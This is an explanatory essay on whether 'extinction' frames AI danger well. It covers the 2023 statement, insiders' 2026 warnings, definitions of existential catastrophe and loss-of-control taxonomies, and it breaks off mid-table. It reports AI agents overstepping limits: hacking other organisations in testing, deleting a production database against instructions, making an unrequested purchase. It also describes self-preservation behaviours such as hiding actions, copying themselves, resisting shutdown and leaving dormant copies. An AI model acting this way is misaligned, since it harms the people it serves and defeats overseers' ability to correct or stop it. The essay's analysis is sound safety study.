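# Is "extinction risk" the right way to describe the dangers of AI?

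## How "extinction" became the word for AI risk

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes the death of every human, leaving no descendants. Since 2023, some of the most cited AI researchers and the heads of several companies that build AI have publicly described AI's danger this way. Many people who also think AI is dangerous would prefer that they didn't. The disagreement is partly about what will happen and partly about framing, which is the choice of which outcome, cause and remedy to emphasize when describing a danger.

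### What AI models are and how they cause harm

Programmers write the rules for tax software, so if it gets a sum wrong, another programmer can look for the faulty line. Developers instead make a modern AI model by training a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on data. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the data is mostly text. In the first stage, called pretraining, a program feeds the network a passage, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the real next word, and shifts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then adjust the numbers further to favour the answers and actions they want.

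The result is a file of numbers that can draft a contract or find a bug but contains no readable explanation of how it does so. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, described such systems to Canadian parliamentarians as "grown—not built". He said thousands of research papers over the past decade have not solved the problem of opacity, the inability of a system's makers to explain its behaviour by inspecting its internal workings. He added that the available tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

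On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes the loop that runs an agent in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. An ordinary program sends the model a description of the goal and the current situation and requests a next step. The program executes whatever the model returns, updates its record of the situation, and starts again. Millions of software developers use agents like this to write and debug code, and nothing in the loop is sinister. How much damage an agent can do depends on which tools it has, how its suggestions are checked before they are executed, and how long people leave it running unwatched.

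People who worry about AI distinguish misuse from malfunction. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that hackers had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Malfunction is harm that nobody intended, such as when an agent goes beyond its task. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so the distinction is not perfectly clear. Researchers speak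 of misalignment when a system causes trouble because it pursues something other than what its makers or users want, and alignment research tries to prevent this.

### The 2023 statement

People feared AI long before they described the danger as "extinction". The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC News. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes a 2014 warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell that AI's long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". An open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was also about control. It asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization" and called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models.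 More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, though few of them worked at the leading AI companies.

Krueger then initiated a single-sentence statement of 22 words, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published with signatures on 30 May 2023. The *Statement on AI Risk* calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, and compares it to pandemics and nuclear war, which also threaten whole societies.

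The statement made news because of who had signed it. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. They included three chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on neural networks, also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and led AI research at Meta, had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta had. Signatories from well outside the industry included the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

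The organisers explained why they kept the statement to one sentence more fully than why they chose the word "extinction". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks and about what to do, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The center came closest to giving a reason for the word in the preamble, where it wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. Krueger remembers human extinction as a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and says researchers feared they would lose their careers for discussing it. If the aim was to break that taboo, a milder word would not have worked. Krueger (2026) has since argued more directly for putting extinction first,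 on the grounds that every other effort at resilience is pointless if humanity does not survive.

The Center for AI Safety always presented extinction as one AI risk among several. In the press release, Hendrycks listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. Disempowerment means that people stay alive but no longer decide what happens to them. A week later, the center's newsletter listed extinction alongside other risks, including bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation.

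The statement's brevity left room for misreading, as one signatory publicly acknowledged within two days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear weapons, was a danger to take seriously without panic, and he was surprised when the headlines were all about extinction. He conceded that he should have paid attention to that word and not to the comparison. His confusion is understandable, since most people think of pandemics and nuclear wars as disasters that leave survivors, which makes the second half of the sentence seem to claim less than the first. The list of names doesn't show how many other signatories read it his way. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI favoured reducing the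 risk but thought that such wording was bound to create alarm and that its authors should be more specific about their concerns.

Governments responded to the statement. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it and said that his government was looking at it "very carefully". In Washington, where the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of AI extinction a few months earlier, a new federal research plan called for work on "existential risk" from AI, the Center for AI Safety reported. But the interest faded. Krueger, who later helped found the British government's AI Safety Institute and soon left it, told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he had hoped for more of a reaction. A Brookings commentary said that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit on AI in early 2025. It welcomed the change, partly because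 it judged that AI capable of threatening people was still remote. Researchers kept using the word "extinction", however. More than 2,000 people, again including Hinton and Bengio, later signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. The call mentions "potential human extinction", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

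### September 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on 7 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

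The next day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, announcing his departure in a series of posts on X. He had worked on pretraining there for four months, after a period at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", a phrase Nolan (2026) quoted in the headline *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) explains as a hypothetical future AI's ability to improve its own capabilities automatically. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and insisted that this was not a marketing stunt.

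People had resigned over safety before, but this time senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI could kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it had no plan yet for solving alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on overseeing AI systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the three statements together, and most readers encountered them as one message.

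The three statements differ slightly. Coxon's date is about 2030 and Hubinger's is 2036, and only Hubinger puts a number on the risk. Marks's brackets matter most for the question of framing, because they include outcomes other than extinction that are about as bad, though he does not name any. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board on 9 September, used different words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". If that happens, Christiano wrote, "most people could die", which would be horrifying but would not be extinction.

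Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described a public that had just discovered p(doom). The term is researchers' slang for a person's informal estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often an unspecified one. Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Amodei had spoken in 2025 of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome. The value of such numbers is disputed. Almost nobody would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, but inside a laboratory the same figure can simply express great uncertainty.

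Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took the post for a blunder or fear marketing. The marketing theory fits Coxon badly, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest, although he still held equity in OpenAI. It doesn't fit Hubinger very well either, since "we have no plan for controlling this" is an odd thing to tell investors. This makes insincerity a weaker explanation for the warning, but it doesn't make the warning true. Newport replied that the alarm really concerned one narrow and badly supervised class of agents. Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do.

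On Saturday, 12 September, Amodei said that the industry should slow down, and outlined a plan for companies and governments to keep increasingly capable models aligned. According to ABC News, he warned that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months. Most coverage conflated this warning with the extinction posts of the same week. But a takeover of the internet is a far more specific event than the end of humanity, much closer in time, and possibly one that people could recover from.

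### The claims inside a framing

A description of a danger can include claims about how bad, likely, and permanent the outcome is, what causes it, and what people should do about it. Here are the main warnings, sorted by these claims.

| Warning | How bad | How likely, and when | How permanent | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | Extinction | No figure or date | Permanent | AI, not further specified | Make it a global priority |
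| Coxon | Everyone dies | Possible by the end of the decade | Permanent | A race to self-improving superintelligence | Other researchers should think twice about their work |
| Hubinger | Everyone dies | More than 10% within a decade | Permanent | Superintelligence without a solution to alignment | Not stated |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | Possible in the next few years | Depends on the outcome | AI developers' technology | Not stated |
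| Christiano | Loss of control; most people could die | "Meaningful risk" in the very near term | Control is gone for good; some people may survive | Superintelligence without robust alignment | More robust alignment before building it |
| Amodei | Agents take over the internet | Possible in six months to a year | Not stated | A swarm of capable agents and too few safeguards | Slow down and build safeguards |

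The word "extinction" describes a harm that is total and permanent, because nobody is left to recover. It doesn't specify the likelihood, the cause or the remedy, which is how people who agreed on little else could sign the same sentence in 2023. For the same reason, two people can both accept the word and still disagree about whether to fear a terrorist with a chatbot or an agent that nobody can switch off.

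Some critics say that "extinction" overstates the danger, because AI could kill or harm a great many people but there is no credible way it could kill everyone. Others, including Lazar, Howard and Narayanan in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), say that the word obscures the danger, because warnings about the end of humanity draw attention away from harms that are more urgent or have already begun. A rival description identifies the danger by its cause and leaves the death toll open: trained systems could fail in ways that nobody consciously designed and that their makers cannot foresee.

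## What "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophic" mean

People use "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophic" interchangeably, which makes it hard to settle whether "extinction" overstates the danger of AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found examples on both sides of the debate. Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement, used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in one article. Aidan Gomez, an AI executive who criticises the focus on such risks, did the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". But the words have separate definitions, and some AI disasters would meet one definition but not another.

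### The original definitions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He called a risk endurable if people can recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is a terminal risk to humanity as a whole. If it came about, it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition is so strict that Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade as endurable.

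He later revised the wording. For Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, an existential risk threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, short of that, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He listed four ways this could happen:

- Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, which means roughly the most advanced technology that physics allows.
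- Humanity survives but never reaches that point, perhaps because civilisation collapses and never recovers.
- Humanity reaches it in a way that irreparably wastes most of what the future could have held.
- Humanity reaches it in good shape and ruins its prospects afterwards.

Only the first of these is extinction, although Bostrom remarked that most earlier discussion had dealt with nothing else.

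In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk of that happening. He divides such catastrophes into three kinds: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a permanent dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can escape. He excludes a new dark age that eventually ends, however awful it is. He leaves the exact threshold vague but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains" (quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis).

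The bar for a global catastrophe is usually lower, and people tend to set it by counting deaths. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed a loose range in 2008, which *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* reproduces. A disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not qualify, one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would, and they left everything in between undecided. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, sets a much higher threshold, the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population (now more than 800 million people) or, as quoted by ScienceAlert, "a comparable impact". *Climate Endgame*, a paper on worst-case climate change, uses thresholds of 10% and 25% and describes them as "partly arbitrary". Laws on AI use other thresholds. So two people who warn of a "global catastrophe" from AI could mean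 minimum death tolls that differ by a factor of 80.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Bostrom and Ord care more about whether a loss is permanent than about how many people die. The reason goes back to a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984 and that Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

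Parfit was counting everything that would have come later as well as the deaths. By deaths alone, his claim looks absurd, because with a population of about 8 billion, the first step kills roughly 7.9 billion people and the second kills another 80 million. But civilisation is a few thousand years old, and he thought Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years. If the 80 million survivors would have rebuilt, killing them also prevents almost all of human history. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, each for about a century, that makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives, or ten million billion. On that count, the second step is more than a million times bigger than the first.

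Bostrom sets out several moral premises that the calculation needs. Lives must usually be worth living. Their value must add up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. And a life's value must not depend on when it takes place, or on whether the person already exists or will exist only if things go well.

Parfit's argument also needs two factual assumptions: that the survivors recover and, less obviously, that humanity then lasts a very long time. If humanity instead faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, it would last only about another thousand years on average. With a billion people alive at a time, that makes about 10 billion future lives, so Parfit's two steps would be nearly the same size.

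Most of the moral objections concern people who don't exist yet. On a simple version of the person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who are never born don't miss anything. This leaves little to count except the deaths and suffering of existing people, so the 99% war is the bigger step. The philosopher James Lenman has argued that it hardly matters when humanity ends, as long as it isn't too soon. Others doubt that extinction would be bad overall, because they think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness or because of the harm people do to other animals.

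Bostrom answers that extinction looks bad from other starting points too. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a vast shared project that includes science, art, the search for a more just society, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Extinction would end that project, while a war with survivors might not. This gives people a reason to care about Parfit's second step, but not to think it is a million times bigger.

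Most people don't share Parfit's view of extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents wanted to prevent extinction but did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allows recovery, although some answers changed when the question did. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* covers Americans and Chinese. Among the first groups surveyed in each country, more than two thirds said that extinction within a century would be bad, and between a fifth and a quarter called it neither good nor bad.

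Even if you accept none of Parfit's premises, you can be alarmed by Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone, since 8 billion deaths are reason enough. Those premises matter when someone argues that preventing extinction should take priority over preventing a much more likely disaster that leaves survivors.

### Greaves's definition

If extinction is so bad mainly because it destroys the future, other ways of destroying the future should count too. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves considered several definitions that might capture them.

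She began with extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. It also wouldn't be a disaster if our descendants slowly evolved into a different species. She therefore refined the concept to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She still found this too narrow, because it omits a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level forever, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently.

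Ord's word "potential" covers those cases, but it is slippery. If it means the best future that is still possible, then a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown has destroyed nothing, because the best future is still possible. Greaves prefers to use expected value, which is the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. In simplified form, an event is an existential catastrophe if

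*value before − value after the event > α × (value before − value after extinction)*

where each "value" is the expected value of the future and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose a good future scores 100, extinction 0, and life under the dictatorship 5. After the takeover there is a 99% chance of 5 and a 1% chance of 100, so the expected value is about 6. That is a loss of 94 points out of 100, which makes the takeover an existential catastrophe even at the 90% threshold.

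Her preferred definition is an event that causes the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The event has to cause the loss, not just reveal it. If a dictatorship secretly makes itself impossible to overthrow and people find out years later, the takeover was the catastrophe.

This is more precise than "potential", but it doesn't settle what people should value. Greaves also uses extinction as her benchmark, and she acknowledges that people who don't think extinction is very bad would need a different one.

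### Four test cases

The definitions give different answers in cases that matter for AI.

| Case | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Global catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of people die and the rest recover | No | No, but it might look like one at the time | Yes |
| Nobody dies, but machines rule people permanently | No | Depends on what makes a future good | Not by counting deaths |
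| A billion people die and institutions survive | No | No | Yes at 10 million deaths or 10% of people; no at 25% |
| Humanity dies out slowly by choice | Yes | Disputed | Not by counting deaths |

The 99% disaster isn't existential for Bostrom or Ord, because people recover. But nobody could be sure of that the day after. If recovery was unlikely at that point, the disaster would count as existential on an expected-value definition. Greaves would call the recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", a term from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. The disaster was never existential if the definition depends on what actually happens. Bostrom expects a collapsed civilisation to be rebuilt eventually, so he thinks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain what would prevent recovery.

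Permanent rule by machines is the hardest case to classify. If people live miserably, it is clearly one of Ord's dystopias. If the machines keep everyone healthy, comfortable and entertained, people would still be disempowered and would have lost control, but Bostrom's and Greaves's definitions are based on the value of the future, not on human control as such. Anyone who thinks self-government is a large part of what makes a future good will call this an existential catastrophe, which Greaves's definition allows, while someone who cares only about welfare may not. The people living through it might not object either. Ord describes "desired dystopias", which people welcome because they share a badly mistaken set of values.

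A billion deaths would be about 12% of the world's population, more than any war or epidemic on record has killed. If institutions survived, this would be neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe, because the reference entry *Existential catastrophe* counts even a collapse of civilisation as existential only if it is global and irreversible. A disaster can therefore be very serious without being existential.

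Bostrom has given two answers on whether voluntary extinction counts as an existential catastrophe. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, a collective decision to stop having children should not count as an existential disaster, but that a mistaken decision would. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction, even one that might be relatively benign. Under the later definition, people could cause an existential catastrophe without anyone dying early or against their will.

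AI raises a further problem because Bostrom and Greaves use "humanity" to include whatever intelligent life might succeed us. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a similar remark by Ord, who does not mean to exclude "successors to Homo sapiens". If a superintelligence killed everyone and built its own civilisation, intelligent life from Earth would still exist. By Bostrom's 2013 wording, this wouldn't strictly be extinction, although in 2002 he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among his extinction scenarios. The outcome could still be an existential catastrophe if, for example, the machines weren't conscious and nobody was left to enjoy what they built. Greaves accepts that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the future still contains many beings whose lives go well.

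Coxon and Hubinger meant human extinction, which would count as extinction whatever the machines did afterward. This would nearly always be an existential catastrophe too, though there are exceptions on some views of value.

### Narrowing the term

Swoboda and colleagues suggest resolving the confusion by reading "existential risk" primarily as the risk of human extinction, because that is what most people in the AI debate are discussing. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, also uses the two terms interchangeably after giving Bostrom's wider definition. An advantage of this reading is that whether any humans are left is a question of fact, while whether humanity has lost its potential is partly a question of values. For this reason, *Climate Endgame* calls the usual definition of existential risk "deeply ambiguous" and an unsound basis for scientific work.

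The drawback is that the narrower reading leaves out permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia, both of which Swoboda and colleagues mention when they propose it. A world that machines rule forever would no longer count as an existential catastrophe, however badly people lived in it. Convergence Analysis instead recommends that people who mean extinction say "extinction", which removes the same confusion and keeps the wider term available.

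### "Similarly bad outcomes" and "doom"

Marks seemed to mean the wider category when he warned of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found the phrase "grimly funny" and asked which outcomes are supposed to be as bad as extinction. Benthall breaks a risk into a hazard, an exposure (the thing of value that could be lost) and the exposure's vulnerability to the hazard. For extinction, the exposure is every human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out. But Hinton was worried about domination when he warned that people who want to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". Benthall points out that domination involves a different exposure, which calls for different evidence about how vulnerable people are.

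The complaint is fair about Marks's phrase but less fair about the idea behind it, because Ord's permanent collapse and permanent dystopia are both attempts to answer Benthall's question. Some philosophers would add futures with enormous suffering, which could be worse than extinction.

It remains unclear how to compare these outcomes, so two readers could agree with everything Marks wrote and still fear different ones. For Parfit, a war that kills 99% of people is far less bad than extinction if the survivors recover. For someone who counts only deaths among people alive today, the same war is 99% as bad, and comfortable lives under permanent machine rule might not count as a bad outcome at all.

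The "doom" in p(doom) is ambiguous in the same way. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use it for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% might think there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and a 9% chance that it takes over and leaves people alive. Someone else with the same p(doom) might think there is a 10% chance of extinction.

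## Loss of control and catastrophes that people survive

Researchers use the term "loss of control" both for an AI takeover that leaves people alive and for one that kills everyone. One official definition is broad enough to include a coding agent that deletes the wrong files, so a warning about loss of control could refer to anything from a minor accident to human extinction.

### The official definitions

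The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law, describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by Bengio, defined it more narrowly, as AI systems being "outside of anyone's control", with "no clear path" to regaining it.

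Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use a real accident to show how much these definitions differ. A coding agent deleted an entire production database, the live data that a running service depends on, although its instructions explicitly prohibited any changes.

Read literally, the Code's definition makes this accident a loss of control. The agent did the opposite of what it was clearly told to do, so nobody could "reliably direct" it, and the definition doesn't require the damage to be large or the problem to last. Under the 2025 report's definition, the accident isn't a loss of control, because people could easily rein the agent in afterwards. Losing the data permanently would have made the accident worse, but people could still have controlled the agent.

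Read literally, the Code also covers much smaller mishaps. When a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator just to find the cheapest eggs, it bought a dozen for $31 without asking. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases. The Code lists loss of control as a "systemic" risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and the egg purchase meets neither condition.

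The International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control changed in 2026. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes the new version, in which nobody controls the AI and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had asked whether "no clear path", the phrase in the old version, covered cases where control could be regained, but only slowly and ruinously. The new version clearly covers them.

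"Extremely costly" is not quantified, but Gruetzemacher takes it to limit the term to catastrophes. That would exclude a December 2025 accident at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent tried to fix a routine bug by deleting and rebuilding the whole production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues see this as an example of how loss of control could begin, though they wrote in June 2026 that nobody had yet confirmed a real case of loss of control.

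None of these definitions mentions deaths. Gruetzemacher notes that even a permanent loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, though he expects most such futures to be worse than they could have been. It is easy to confuse loss of control with extinction. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on a transition after which "we no longer have a say in what happens". Gardels then lists possible outcomes, from cyberattacks on infrastructure to "extinction", but he explains "extinction" as meaning that AI no longer needs humans or has to share their morals, which people could survive for a very long time.

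### Active and passive loss of control

People can lose control of AI in two ways. In active loss of control, an AI system works against the people meant to control it, for example by hiding what it is doing, copying itself to other computers or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions until they no longer meaningfully oversee them, because the system is too fast or complicated to follow or has been right so often that nobody checks.

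Passive loss of control can happen without a deceptive or especially clever AI. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts in security, AI and related fields, found that human oversight gets worse as agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what an agent has done, and eventually hand over authority without meaning to. If this happened across a whole society, the result would be gradual disempowerment.

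Gruetzemacher makes a slightly different distinction, between adversarial and accidental loss of control. Adversarial loss is close to active loss. Accidental loss includes overdependence on AI, but also groups of AI systems that interact too quickly for people to intervene, such as agents whose competition for electricity or money escalates beyond human control. This can happen even if people haven't trusted the systems too much and none of the systems is trying to escape.

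He makes this distinction because the two kinds call for different emergency measures. An accidental process usually stops once somebody breaks the connection that drives it, so he recommends automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading when a stock market crashes. An adversarial AI adapts, and might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices to wait for people to switch everything back on. For that case he proposes escalating measures, starting with closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, then shutting down networks and data centres, and finally cutting the power.

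The last step, shutting down critical infrastructure, would itself be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher accepts that it could do terrible damage and thinks it would be justified only to prevent an existential outcome. People could therefore regain control of an AI but find that the shutdown had caused most of the casualties.

He also proposes preparing so that fewer losses of control are permanent. Hardware that only people can operate, such as a physical shutdown switch at a power station, might make it possible to recover from an otherwise permanent loss of control, even if the recovery was very expensive. If he is right, whether a loss of control is permanent depends partly on what people built beforehand as well as on how capable the AI is.

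### Putting loss of control on a scale

Stix and colleagues dealt with the range of definitions by sorting events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing anything further and to halt whatever it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence is therefore different from permanence in Bostrom's or Ord's sense. A war that governments could easily halt would have low persistence, even if the destruction it had already caused was permanent.

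This gives them three categories:

- **Deviation** does limited harm and is easy to contain. The deleted database and the eggs belong here, and Stix and colleagues would rather not call such events loss of control at all.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In one scenario they cite, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people pull the systems offline. Recovery is slow.
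- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

To see which of these is usually meant in writing on AI, they reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for scenarios, meaning detailed stories of how AI leads to a particular outcome or detailed arguments that it could. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, including the Code's and the 2025 report's. Only 12 of the 40 were concrete enough to estimate what the outcome would cost.

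Four of the 12 concrete scenarios ended in human extinction. People survived the other eight, which were two disruptions of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

The review counts the scenarios people have written down, which depend on what they find worth writing about, so it doesn't show that a third of AI disasters would be extinctions. Stix and colleagues point out that the count may also be skewed, because the harm from extinction is unusually easy to put a figure on, so extinction scenarios pass the review's last filter more easily. They offer two explanations for why there aren't more extinction scenarios. Such scenarios involve so many unknowns that they are hard to describe clearly, or there may not be many ways for everyone to die.

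### What the dollar figures leave out

Each of the 12 scenarios got its place on the chart from an estimate of its economic cost. The reasoning is that disasters generally cost more when they hurt more people, and also when they last longer, as blackouts do. Stix and colleagues converted dollars into a score with this formula:

*score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost in dollars) ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)*

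A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, at the extinction end of the chart, scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. They took the figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The base-10 logarithm of 1.4 billion is about 9.15 and that of 550 trillion is about 14.74, so the boundary scores 9.15 ÷ 14.74 × 100, or about 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

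Since every scenario was above the boundary, Stix and colleagues infer that people don't use "loss of control" for smaller events. They may be right, but people may also use the term for smaller events, such as the loss of a database, without writing detailed scenarios about them.

The scale makes very different events look close together. An accident that costs $1 million scores 41, although extinction costs 550 million times as much. Extinction scores 38 points higher than a national-level event but costs nearly 400,000 times as much.

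The $550 trillion value placed on extinction is also surprisingly low. It comes to about $69,000 for each of 8 billion people, while American regulators usually value preventing a single death at more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, the deaths alone would cost $80,000 trillion and score about 115, above the scale's intended maximum of 100.

A higher price wouldn't fix the more basic problem, which is that the scale barely distinguishes nearly everyone dying from everyone dying. If cost rises in proportion to deaths, Parfit's war that kills 99% of people scores 99.97. That leaves only 0.03 points for everything Parfit thought mattered most about extinction.

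Using one estimate for both axes also puts every scenario on the diagonal, with persistence equal to severity, so the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues say that severity and persistence aren't always equivalent, but think they are close enough for these 12 cases. They invite other researchers to find a better method, perhaps one based on health or wellbeing.

The approach would break down for an AI that seizes power permanently without hurting anybody. Its persistence would be as high as possible, but it might have no economic cost, and the economy might even grow. The formula doesn't work when the cost is zero. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their study because of its "uncertain nature", yet they describe the upper boundary of their chart as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. A peaceful and permanent takeover fits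 that description but can't be plotted on the chart.

Even without the dollar figures, the three categories are useful for describing how an event ended, but they are less useful while it is still going on. Stix and colleagues warn that a scenario can cascade from one category into the next, and that it may be hard to identify the moment when people lost control.

### Control and recovery are separate questions

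It helps to ask separately whether anyone controls the AI and whether humanity can recover. Every combination of answers is at least conceivable.

| Is anyone in control of the AI? | Humanity can recover | People survive, but humanity can't recover | Nobody survives |
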